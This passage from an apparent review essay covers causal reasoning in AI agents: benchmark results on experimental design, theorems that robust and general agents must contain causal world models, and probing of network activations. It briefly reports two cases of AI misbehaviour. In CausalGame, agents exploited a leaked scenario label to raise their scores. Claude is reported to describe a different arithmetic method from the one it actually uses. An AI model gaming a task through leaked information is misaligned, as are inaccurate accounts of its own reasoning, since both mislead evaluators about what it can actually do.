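Reinforcement learning does not reveal hidden causes. A system trained in one environment learns what works there on average. In the maze experiments, the learners using GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn all practised in the environment during training, and still failed when the wind changed. They were rewarded for resembling the expert rather than for reaching the goal, so this is not a full test of reinforcement learning. But practice under one wind pattern did not discourage them from using the compass.

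A system also learns only about actions it has tried. If it always takes two actions together, it cannot learn from experience which of them brought the reward. To find out, it must vary one while holding the other fixed, as in a controlled experiment, and ordinary reward does not always encourage that.

The reward may itself come from a predictor trained on fixed data. Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between answers. Li and colleagues point out that hidden factors such as mood, culture and social norms influence these choices. A language model trained against such a reward model learns how its answers affect the score, which may differ from how they affect the user, so it can learn to pursue the wrong goal.

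Trial and error is easy only in some settings. A coding agent can run a program thousands of times and see whether it works, but Guo and colleagues note that exploration on a real robot brings risks and ties up staff. Where a system can make few attempts or can't undo its mistakes, it has to rely mostly on recordings, simulations and what it has learned from related tasks.

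## How well AI agents find causes by experiment

To find causes by experiment, an agent has to choose each experiment and use the result to decide what to try next. Question-and-answer tests can't measure this skill, because they give the agent the evidence. A language model is trained mostly on text that people wrote, so it is not obvious how it would acquire the skill.

### Learning to experiment from records

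Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a network can learn to find causes by experiment through imitation alone, if the recordings it learns from contain experiments. They built an environment with five variables, A to E, and drew a new causal graph for every episode. An expert program first intervened on each variable in turn and noted the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used its results to choose the best intervention. A network learned to copy the expert from recordings alone, by behavioural cloning. In the training graphs D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the test graphs E depended mainly on D.

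In the test, the network chose its own actions and earned close to the maximum reward. It ran experiments on the new graphs, then used a causal link that appeared in none of the recordings. Its choices were also closer to the expert's than those of four simpler rules, two of which relied only on correlations.

This works because the network can learn both parts of the strategy by prediction. The first part, intervening on every variable once, is a fixed routine. In the second part, the network has the results in its input and only has to predict what the expert would do after seeing them. The delusion in the slot-machine example arose because the expert already knew which arm was best. It doesn't arise here because the expert has to find out by experiment, and the network sees the same results.

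The network did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues let it only watch the variables before choosing, in both training and testing, instead of experimenting on them. It also did worse when the training recordings covered fewer graph structures. The original training set covered 1,277. With 428, the network handled new graphs less well, and with 195 it did poorly.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In their game, the player earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in colour, shape or texture. Only one of these properties matters in each game, and the player has to find out which by altering objects and seeing which ones earn a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three properties mattered. Chinchilla could then play games in which the third property mattered,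 but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

Lampinen and colleagues offer these results as a reply to Pearl's 2018 argument. They don't claim that passive learning is as good as learning by intervening, and their tasks had few variables and few possible actions. So passive training can in principle teach models to experiment, but we need harder tests to measure how well today's models have learned to do it.

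### Direct and total effects

In 2026 several groups built such tests as sandboxes, which are simulated worlds where a hidden causal model generates all the data. The agent uses a limited budget of observations and interventions, then submits its conclusions. Because the researchers know the hidden model, they can check the conclusions and judge how useful each experiment was.

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask agents to find the direct causes of an outcome and the size of each direct effect. The variables have random strings for names, so a model cannot recite the answer. A small invented example shows what "direct" means here. Suppose that a shop's adverts bring in visitors, and visitors buy things:

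adverts → visitors → sales

Each advert brings in 2 visitors, and each visitor spends 3 dollars. One more advert then raises sales by 2 × 3 = 6 dollars, which is its total effect. Its direct effect is zero, because adverts change sales only by way of visitors. With X for adverts, M for visitors and Y for sales, the two effects are

total: E[Y|do(X=x+1)] − E[Y|do(X=x)] = 6

direct: E[Y|do(X=x+1, M=m)] − E[Y|do(X=x, M=m)] = 0

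where E stands for the average. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter has to add an advert and hold the number of visitors fixed, for instance by counting people in at the door. An experiment that varies the adverts and leaves the visitors free will make adverts look like a direct cause of sales.

In a linear model, the total effect is the sum of the effects along every path from cause to outcome, and each path's effect is the product of the numbers along it. Suppose the adverts also annoy customers, and each one directly lowers sales by 6 dollars. The total effect is then 2 × 3 − 6 = 0, so an experiment that varies only the adverts would miss their direct effect on sales.

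A shopkeeper who only wants more sales can use the total effect of adverts, but the direct effects matter once a step between adverts and sales changes. When the shop is full, for example, adverts can't bring in more visitors, and the figure of 6 dollars no longer holds. An agent that confuses the two kinds of effect may plan well in familiar conditions but badly when part of the mechanism breaks down.

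### Where the errors come from

Liu and colleagues ran 13 models through 6,727 episodes, 3,802 of which used linear models. An agent can buy rows of passive records or pay more for an experiment that compares two randomly chosen groups under different settings.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the results of ready-made experiments, which tested its reasoning separately from its experimental design. It found the exact set of direct causes in 14 of 15 cases when each experiment varied one candidate cause and held the others fixed. It succeeded in 9 of 15 when the experiments left the other variables free and so measured total effects. In a separate trial, the model had the causal graph and only needed to measure the effects with its own experiments, but it ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

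Liu and colleagues then traced the wrong answers in the linear episodes to the first step where the evidence was insufficient. They attribute 94.4% of these errors to experimental design. In most cases, the agent had never experimented on the variable. In others, it had not held the remaining variables fixed or had used too small a sample.

The 94.4% figure counts only evidence from experiments. Every variable in this sandbox is visible, so an agent can also find the direct causes from passive records, using a regression that adjusts for the other variables. Liu and colleagues ran this regression on the records that the agents had bought, and gave credit wherever it produced the right answer. The share of errors due to experimental design then fell to 31.3%. In most of the remaining cases, the agent already had the data to settle the question but never did the analysis, which is a failure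 of inference. The 94.4% also mostly reflects one older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made 2,876 of the 3,091 errors in the breakdown by model.

A scripted program that ran the same regression found the exact set of causes in 98.7% of trials, using a fifth of the default budget. Six language models, given a larger budget in the same five worlds, found it in a third of 48 episodes. If a hidden variable affected both a candidate cause and the outcome, the regression would fail but an experiment would still work, so experiments matter more outside the sandbox than in it.

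Making the budget 125 times larger raised exact recovery from 17% to 78%, mainly because the agents tested more variables. They ran no controlled experiments below the top budget, and only 15% of episodes at the top budget contained one. Limiting how much data an agent could buy at once raised recovery from 21% to 64%, apparently because the limit imposed a sensible sample size that the agents had not worked out for themselves.

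OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models, found the exact set of causes in all of a fixed set of 15 cases. Without being told to, it ran controlled experiments, which hold the other variables fixed. Two other models also did this unprompted but scored only 60% and 53%, so running controlled experiments isn't enough on its own. Three weaker models ran them only after being given a written five-step procedure that required them, and then scored 87%, 73% and 40%.

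The same divide appeared among more models in the nonlinear episodes, where a variable's effect depends on its level and the agent has to estimate a curve. Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, typically ran 5 to 12 controlled experiments per episode without guidance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically ran none.

### Repairing a failing system

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a broader task than naming the causes of one outcome. Something has gone wrong in a system such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, and the agent has to find out what and recommend a repair. It can adjust about 25 controls and measure 26 signals. It can run 15 experiments, and in each it either records 400 units as they are or tries any combination of settings on 400 new units.

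In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at only 12.1 pulses a day, which sets off a nutrient problem that damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Raising irrigation to the best setting, 25.6, lifts the weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre. Some treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause, and others do harm. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also correlate with yield, but only because all three depend on which group of plants a unit belongs to. The variable names are realistic, but Chen and colleagues assign the causal roles at random, so an agent can't rely on what it knows about greenhouses.

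A repair counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement. To be accepted, an answer must also include a largely correct account of the causes. On a set of 54 worlds, the acceptance rate was 43% for GPT-6 Astra, 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. Single runs are unreliable, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same worlds.

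Each of the nine causal structures defeats a different kind of repair chosen from correlations without testing. The table gives, for each structure, the percentage of repairs that worked.

| What makes the world hard | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded signal looks like the cause | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| The passive records leave out some units | 56 | 50 | 58 |
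| The correlation points the wrong way | 56 | 39 | 38 |
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 83 | 61 | 65 |
| A control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| The best dose lies in the middle of the range | 72 | 61 | 37 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61 | 50 | 3 |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 6 | 0 | 0 |

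Models differed widely in the row for controls that work in combination, where GPT-6 Astra solved most of the worlds and Claude Opus 5.5 almost none. The 25 controls form 300 possible pairs, so no agent could try every pair in turn with 15 experiments. Every model failed in the last two rows, where GPT-6 Astra's 6% is one success in 18 attempts. Agents rarely recommended repairs for both causes. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the exact treatment rule for the subgroups three times, but left out the repair for the other cause each time.

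Chen and colleagues compared the agents with a simple script that has no understanding of the system. The script takes one batch of passive measurements, ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and adjusts the dose of the best one or two. It repaired 51% of the worlds, while GPT-6 Astra repaired 53%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the script kept all its data, while an agent was shown only its latest result and its own notes unless it used code to reread the stored data. In a run that gave it the full history, GPT-6 Astra repaired 65%. Like the agents, the script failed on worlds with two independent causes, and it could not explain the mechanism well.

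This result counts against one step of the critics' argument. The worlds are full of misleading correlations, and the script starts with only correlations. It succeeds about half the time because it treats them as hypotheses and tests them. A system that starts without a causal model can therefore make considerable progress in a complicated setting if it can run a few experiments and a wrong guess does no lasting damage.

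Most leading models score much higher when they are given the causal question. In a second part of ACED, the agent answers questions such as whether one variable affects another, and can gather data for up to four turns. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of these yes-or-no questions correctly with at least one agent design. Harder questions require a complete list of causes or the best action under a constraint. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% on these and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90%, although Gemini could repair almost nothing.

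GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit this pattern. It was the best at repairs but scored between 41% and 77% on the harder questions, depending on the software around it. At the low end, it did no better than when it guessed without data. The four-turn limit may have lowered its scores, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### Stopping early and seeing only survivors

An agent can also make good predictions without finding the causes. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents measurements of some crystals, lets them experiment on another, and asks them to predict the resonance frequency of a further crystal that follows the same hidden equations. In worlds with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of cases when it had only passive records, but its causal graphs had an F1 score of 47 out of 100. When it could also intervene, it predicted correctly in 80%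 of cases and its graph score rose to 80. An agent doesn't need the graph to predict the frequency, much as the ice cream vendor could judge how much stock to bring from the number of people in shorts.

The agents in CausaLab usually stopped after using about half of their interventions. Successful agents also stopped early, but their final theories mostly agreed with the data they had collected, while the theories from failed runs contradicted it. Yang and colleagues made the agent check its theory against its own data before answering, which raised accuracy in worlds with four variables from 48% to 60%.

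Yang and colleagues also replaced the agent's own experiments with a well-chosen series of interventions. GPT-5 mini's predictions improved from 48% to 90% correct, but its graphs got worse. They conclude that seeing the results of someone else's experiments is no substitute for choosing one's own. This seems to conflict with Claude Sonnet 4.6's success on ready-made experiments, but Liu and colleagues asked it only for the direct causes of one variable, while CausaLab scores the whole graph. CausaLab's worlds have at most seven variables, and the models tested in it are now old.

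Selection bias, where the data leave out cases for a reason connected with the outcome, is a harder problem. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a game built around it. The agent designs drones by choosing how strongly to protect each of seven parts. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design, but it sees the damage only on the drones that return.

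In one group of scenarios, bad weather can destroy a drone's antenna, and a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 drones lose their antennas and 80 of them return, while only 40 of the 100 with working antennas do. Two thirds of the 120 survivors have a broken antenna. An agent might conclude that the antenna needs more protection, which would lead to more losses. It can avoid this mistake by sending out drones with weaker antennas and comparing how many come back.

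Of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5 produced the best final designs, which averaged 68.0% survival. Designs chosen at random reached 52%, and the best possible designs reach between 78% and 85%, depending on the scenario. Removing the selection bias raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5%. Extra reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its ordinary reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest.

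AI judges gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions. The judges agreed only moderately on this point, but the agents' designs also suggest that causal reasoning was rare. In about three quarters of the sessions on the antenna scenarios, the agent tried at most two settings for at least one part. In about a tenth, it found the right level of antenna protection and then submitted a worse one. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 got 70% survival with a weak antenna and then doubled the antenna's protection in its final design.

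An agent that is poor at finding the causes inside a task can still find a way around the task. A label in the *CausalGame* simulator's interface gave away the name of the hidden scenario, and survival was 18.5 points higher on average in trials where agents noticed it. The paper's main results come from trials run after the label was removed.

### What the strongest models still get wrong

The records from ACED show at which stage an investigation failed. In 59% of worlds, Claude Opus 5.5 ran a test that changed only a control acting on the true cause, and in 44% it moved that control in the helpful direction. For GPT-6 Astra the figures were 94% and 89%. Yet GPT-6 Astra tried a repair that worked in only half of its investigations. Its failed answers most often lacked a second control or the right dose. When an agent had tried a working repair, it recommended that repair 95% of the time.

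Current agents can therefore recognise a decisive result when they have one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) found a similar division of skills in a chemistry task, where agents have five experiments to work out which of 20 mechanisms drives a reaction. The weaker models were often good at judging which mechanisms remained plausible, but less reliable at predicting what each mechanism would produce in a new experiment. They also seemed worse at choosing experiments that would tell the mechanisms apart, although human chemists supported that finding less consistently.

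The stronger models did all of this well, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat two standard statistical methods for choosing experiments. The same model could repair almost nothing in ACED. One likely reason is that the chemistry task lists the possible explanations and shows how well each one fits after every experiment, while ACED does neither.

Models still make some errors of inference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often mistook total effects for direct ones, and many models drew the wrong conclusion from the surviving drones. Models may also claim too many causal links. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did so, and that both recovered hidden graphs less well than the PC algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions. The paper presents these results as a calibration of the test, and randomly drawn graphs scored about as well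 as GPT-5.4. None of these tests of inference included the GPT-6 models, but in ACED, GPT-6 Astra correctly explained the causes in most of the worlds it repaired.

Part of the difficulty lies in the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate in ACED rose from 41% to 56% when it could see its full history. *Schema* (2026) describes a system that makes an agent write its theory of an unfamiliar environment as a program, test the program and revise it. With this system, agents discovered hidden rules about as well as people do and solved all 21 public games in the DiG-bench test. Failures caused by the surrounding software may disappear without any change to the model.

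Failing to vary one thing at a time is largely a fault of weaker models, and GPT-6 Astra no longer does it in these sandboxes. It is weakest at deciding what to try after the first promising result, especially when a problem has more than one cause. An agent that stops at the first improvement will fail on such problems. The unused budgets in CausaLab suggest that agents do stop too soon, although GPT-6 Astra was not tested there. The weakness also appears outside artificial worlds. Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *EurekaBench* that, on 26 problems from current science, GPT-6 Astra predicted almost as accurately as the human solutions but supported fewer than half as many scientific insights. They attribute this partly to agents not running experiments that would reduce their uncertainty.

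## What an agent must know to act well across many tasks

The experiments so far measured how well particular systems find and use causes. Several theorems instead concern what an agent must have learned if it already acts well in a wide enough range of situations. They bear on the third step of the critics' argument, that planning in a complex world needs a causal model, which the critiques of 2018 left mostly undefended. A proof of that step helps the critics, because it means that a network without a causal model can't be broadly competent. But it also means that any broadly competent network must have such a model, however its developers trained it.

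The good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state of a system in a fixed way, and the response could be the same in every state. People often cite the theorem as proof that anything which controls a system well must contain a model of it, but it doesn't show this, as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They proved a stronger result.

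### Acting well when the environment changes

In this setup, an agent makes a decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of its environment. The agent's regret is the gap between its average score and the best achievable average. An intervention changes the environment, for instance by fixing a variable, adding a constant to it or swapping its values. Interventions can also be mixed at random, with one happening with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies but gets no practice under the new conditions.

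Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent decides optimally under every such mixture, its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the score, including variables the agent can't observe. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, explains the intuition. An agent that keeps its score high despite all kinds of disturbance must know how its score depends on the variables that directly affect it. It must then know what affects those variables, and so on back through the graph.

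The proof gives a procedure for reading the model off the agent's decisions, which is to find the mixtures at which the best decision changes. The porch lights can illustrate it. Suppose that an agent bets every evening on whether Ben's light will be on. It sees neither light, and it scores 1 if it is right and 0 if not. With probability q a visitor switches Ann's light on, and otherwise the visitor switches Ben's light off. If Ben copies Ann with probability 0.8, the average scores are

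betting "on": 0.8q

betting "off": 0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q

The two scores are equal at q = 1/1.6 = 0.625, so a perfect agent changes its bet there. If Ann copies Ben instead, switching her light on leaves his with a 50% chance of being on. The scores are then 0.5q and 1 − 0.5q, so betting "on" never scores higher. An observer who knows the scoring rule and sees only the bets can tell the two cases apart, and can calculate the 0.8 as 1/(2 × 0.625). By the causal hierarchy theorem, the observer could not have calculated that number from notes on ordinary evenings. In larger environments, the observer fixes every variable except one and checks whether changing any of the fixed values alters the probabilities of the remaining variable.

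Now suppose the agent is imperfect, but its average score is always within 0.05 of the best. The scores of the two bets differ by |1.6q − 1|, so the agent may make the worse bet when q is between 0.594 and 0.656. Depending on where in that range it switches, the observer will estimate the 0.8 as anything from 0.76 to 0.84. The observer may miss weak causes altogether. If switching on Ann's light raised the chance that Ben's is on from 0.50 to only 0.52, an agent that always bet "off" would score at most 0.04 below the best, which is within its limit.

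Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To judge their risks well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases and symptoms are causally related. A medical AI that performed as well under as many changes would need a similarly accurate causal model.

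They also proved the converse, that a good enough causal model is enough to work out good decisions under any of these interventions, for any score that depends on the same variables. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) extends this side of the theory to agents that don't know what has changed. Such an agent tracks how likely each possible environment and state is, and a standard type of planning method still works.

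### What the proof assumes

The argument assumes that the agent knows what has changed, but its conclusion also applies to agents that don't. An agent that copes without this information could also cope with it, by ignoring it, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one.

A more serious requirement is that the agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, separately and in mixtures. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes will have a less complete causal model, but they don't prove it. The theorem also leaves out tasks in which one decision is best whatever happens, such as wearing a seat belt, which a driver can always do without any model of accidents.

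Most importantly for planning, the theorem covers only decisions that affect the score without first changing the environment. This includes bets, diagnoses and classifications, where the agent judges a situation without changing it, but excludes most robotics and reinforcement learning. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and shows how to apply the result to sequences of decisions in partly observed environments. It also identifies conditions under which one robust agent's decisions are enough to work out the best decisions for other agents in the same environment.

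An earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives the example of a program that controls a sprinkler. The program knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Its score goes up if the grass is wet and down if it uses the sprinkler, so its decision affects the score partly through the grass. In that version of the proof, the observer must already know the part of the graph immediately around the decision, including how the decision affects the variables it acts on directly. The observer can then infer the rest of the environment from the agent's choices. The proof therefore assumes an important part of what a planner needs to know, the direct effects of its own actions.

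None of this explains how an agent could acquire its causal model. Richens and Everitt stress that if the training data don't determine the model, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these changes. A network trained only on notes about the porch lights cannot know how to bet once the visitor starts interfering. This consequence is the most useful one for the critics, because it means that the limits on what observation can establish also limit what a passively trained network can reliably do. The argument is weaker for systems that also learn from reports of experiments or from the results of their own actions.

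### Pursuing many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a table of these transition probabilities.

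A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Let n be the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. Let d be the agent's failure rate, which means that its chance of success on every goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − d times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate that an observer can recover from the agent's choices, then for any n above 1

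|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with d = 0.1, the largest possible error at n = 10 is √(0.5 / (9 × 0.9)), or about 0.25. A model with that much error is poor, since its estimate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. At n = 100 the largest possible error falls to 0.075. The table gives the largest possible error for other values.

| Transition probability | Failure rate | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
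|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate needs an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But that model can still miss rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, an error of 0.015 is larger than the probability itself, so an agent that is good at goals of 100 steps could still treat the transition as impossible. An agent can therefore have a low failure rate on most goals and still not know about rare events that are very harmful.

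The proof again finds the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with an unknown probability P. It achieves its goal if it turns left first and the door then opens at most r times in ten pushes, or if it turns right first and the door then opens more than r times. The first turn is a bet on how often the door will open. If P is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65, so a perfect agent turns right when r is 2 and left when r is 3. An observer who sees only these turns can conclude that P is between 0.26 and 0.36, and more pushes would narrow the range.

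Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents did not meet the theorem's main condition, since each failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

### Why one-step goals need no model

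The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. A robot that must get through one of two doors on its next push only needs to know which door opens more often. It would make the same choice whether the doors opened 60% and 50% of the time or 6% and 5%. Richens and colleagues proved that even when such an agent is optimal, its choices put no useful limit on any transition probability.

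When a task takes several steps, the sizes of the probabilities matter as well as their ranking. A route through two doors that each open 60% of the time succeeds 36% of the time, which is worse than a route through a single door that opens 50% of the time. If the two doors each opened 80% of the time, their route would succeed 64% of the time and be the better one. The best plan changes even though the ranking of the doors stays the same. A system may therefore react well from moment to moment without a world model, and success at long tasks is better evidence that it has one.

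### Why new environments demand more than new goals

Richens and colleagues also compared their theorem with the one from 2024, and concluded that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose an agent can send a message to Ann and Ben's street every evening, and knows how often each combination of lights follows if it sends the message and if it doesn't. These frequencies are enough to plan for any goal about the lights, such as getting both on three evenings in a row. The agent needn't know who copies whom, because either arrangement can produce the same frequencies.

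If Ann's lamp breaks, it does matter who copies whom. Ben's light will usually be off too if he copies her, but he will carry on as before if she copies him. The table covers only the street with a working lamp, so it can't be used to tell which will happen. The shopkeeper who knew only the total effect of adverts had a similar problem when the shop filled up.

The table still contains causal knowledge, because it records the effects of the agent's own actions, which are interventions. Success at many goals in one environment therefore shows that an agent knows the effects of its actions there. It doesn't show that the agent knows how the other parts of the environment affect one another, which the agent would need to know when one of them breaks or changes.

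### Random choices, partial views and memory

The 2025 theorem applies to agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances and see the full state of the environment. Work published in 2026 relaxed both conditions.

An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the options in an either-or goal, like the one with the door, has at least half the best possible chance of success. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) therefore required a failure rate below one half, and proved that such an agent's choices still determine a world model. The bound on the model's error is somewhat weaker than in the original theorem. With P = 0.5, d = 0.1 and goals of 201 steps, it is 0.079 rather than 0.053. Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that don't choose at random, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough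 to determine a world model.

The same result holds when the agent sees only part of the environment, or nothing at all. This is less impressive because the best strategy for the goals in this proof is to make the right first choice and then move at random until the required events have happened. The goals refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent in a place where everything looks alike could be optimal and know nothing about the place. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the proof, since moving at random takes a long time.

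Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the requirement that an agent succeed on every goal with one that it succeed on average. This fits real agents better, because they tend to do well at many tasks and fail completely at some. The resulting bound on the model's average error has two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/√n as the goals get longer. The other is proportional to the average regret and doesn't shrink with longer goals, because an agent could be perfect on most transitions and still fail on a few.

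Nayebi's results for partly observed environments concern what an agent must remember and predict. If two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them will lose too often after at least one of them. Plain bets show only which outcome the agent treats as more likely, so the same bets fit a probability of 0.6 and one of 0.9. To recover the probability, an observer can offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance to find where the agent switches. In the fully observed case, the recovered model covers the effects of the agent's actions but generally not counterfactuals. Nayebi also stresses that an agent needs to make only the distinctions that its tasks test.

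In all these results except those on memory, an observer recovers the model by giving the agent different goals or conditions and comparing its choices. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, studied an agent that isn't told which environment it is in. They proved that if two environments call for different actions in the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different memory in each when it gets there. Different memories alone don't amount to a world model, so to recover the effects of actions, they also had to assume that the memory contains enough to predict how well each action would serve a set of additional test goals.

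One experiment used a small maze where a corridor leads to a fork. In half the episodes, the controls for "up" and "down" are swapped. Networks without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time, although always picking one direction would have achieved 50%. Networks with memory reached it 75% to 88% of the time. A simple classifier that read the networks' internal state could not identify the version of the maze when they first arrived at the fork. After they had tried one arm and come back, its accuracy was at least 97% for the networks with memory, but still at chance for those without. Memory doesn't explain all the differences in success, however. A network with both memory and a label naming the version scored only 78%, while a simpler one with the label and no memory scored 100%, so some designs were harder to train.

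### General competence is at least as hard as modelling the world

Under the heading "Limits on strong AI", Richens and colleagues argue that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. Such a model is hard to learn because the world is open and unpredictable, and the data are limited and confounded by hidden causes. Where nobody can learn a good enough model in advance, an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at long tasks and will have to learn as it goes, at the speed the environment responds.

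This argument supports the critics better than the 2018 papers did, because it doesn't depend on a system's design or how it learns, but that also means it isn't specific to neural networks. Richens and colleagues say it applies to any agent, "natural or artificial", and people manage to plan in the same open world with very imperfect models. The argument gives no reason to think that the limit for machines is lower than the limit for people.

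The theorem's proof requires an agent to succeed at only a small set of simple goals. An agent that has learned the environment well enough to do this has, in principle, the knowledge to pursue any other goal in that environment. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain how systems trained on a limited range of tasks become able to do others. An incentive to learn a model doesn't ensure that training will produce one, but it counts against the view that training for performance can yield only shallow associations.

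### What follows for actual systems

The critics need the contrapositive of the theorems, which is a claim about systems that lack a model. For the 2025 result, this claim is quite weak. If no accurate model can be recovered from an agent's choices, the agent must exceed the failure rate d on at least one goal of up to n steps. That goal might be one nobody would set, such as an odd bet on how often a door will open. Nayebi's version implies poor results on average, but only over a family of such bets. Neither result shows how badly an agent without a good model would do at writing software or running a business.

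Current systems don't clearly meet the theorems' conditions. Even GPT-6 Astra repaired only about half of the ACED worlds, which is far from low regret under every change. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that today's language-model agents have only partial world models, scattered across prompts, weights, stored data, tools and control software. The theorems can't confirm or refute this, because they establish how good an agent's model is only when the agent performs well. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, an agent may know its environment well and still plan badly.

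The word "contain" in the title of the 2025 paper also overstates what the proof shows. We can work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, but that doesn't show the agent uses a model when it plans. A huge table listing the best move for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would, so finding out what a network computes requires looking inside it.

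An agent may also be able to get the information it lacks during the task. Richens and Everitt's result for agents concerns systems that must cope with a change without retraining. An agent that can collect data after the change may get the knowledge from those data instead of needing it beforehand, as with the simple script in ACED.

Finally, the theorems allow an agent to be highly competent in a narrow domain. An agent that works in one stable setting needs to know only that setting, as accurately as its tasks require, and can be ignorant of everything that doesn't affect its score. Richens and Everitt mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately, although researchers found that it did not improve their understanding of the underlying biochemistry.

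## What has been found inside trained networks

An agent's choices can't show how it made them, and its own explanation may be wrong. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI microscope reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*, the language model Claude does sums along two parallel paths, one for a rough estimate and one for the exact figure, but describes a different method when asked how it got the answer. Researchers therefore examine a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input.

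### Probes and edits

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations. For a network that plays a board game, they record the activations at thousands of positions, note what was on each square, and train the probe to predict each square's contents from the activations. The network itself stays fixed. The simplest probes are linear, which means they compute a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and choose the answer with the highest sum.

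A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Suppose that two units, u and v, carry the same number on every normal input, and that the network's output is 3u. A probe could read the number from v without error, although v has no effect on the output. Researchers can detect this by setting v to a new value, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the output changes. This edit is an intervention on the activations, whereas a probe only measures an association between the activations and a fact.

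A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself from raw information passing through the network. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on an untrained network and compare the results. Even when a probe can read the current state, the network may not be able to predict the next one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrated this with a planner that has to swing up a pole hinged to a cart. They added errors to the planner's predictions of what its actions would do, but left its record of the current state intact. The planner's reward fell, although probes still read the state perfectly.

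### A game board inside a move predictor

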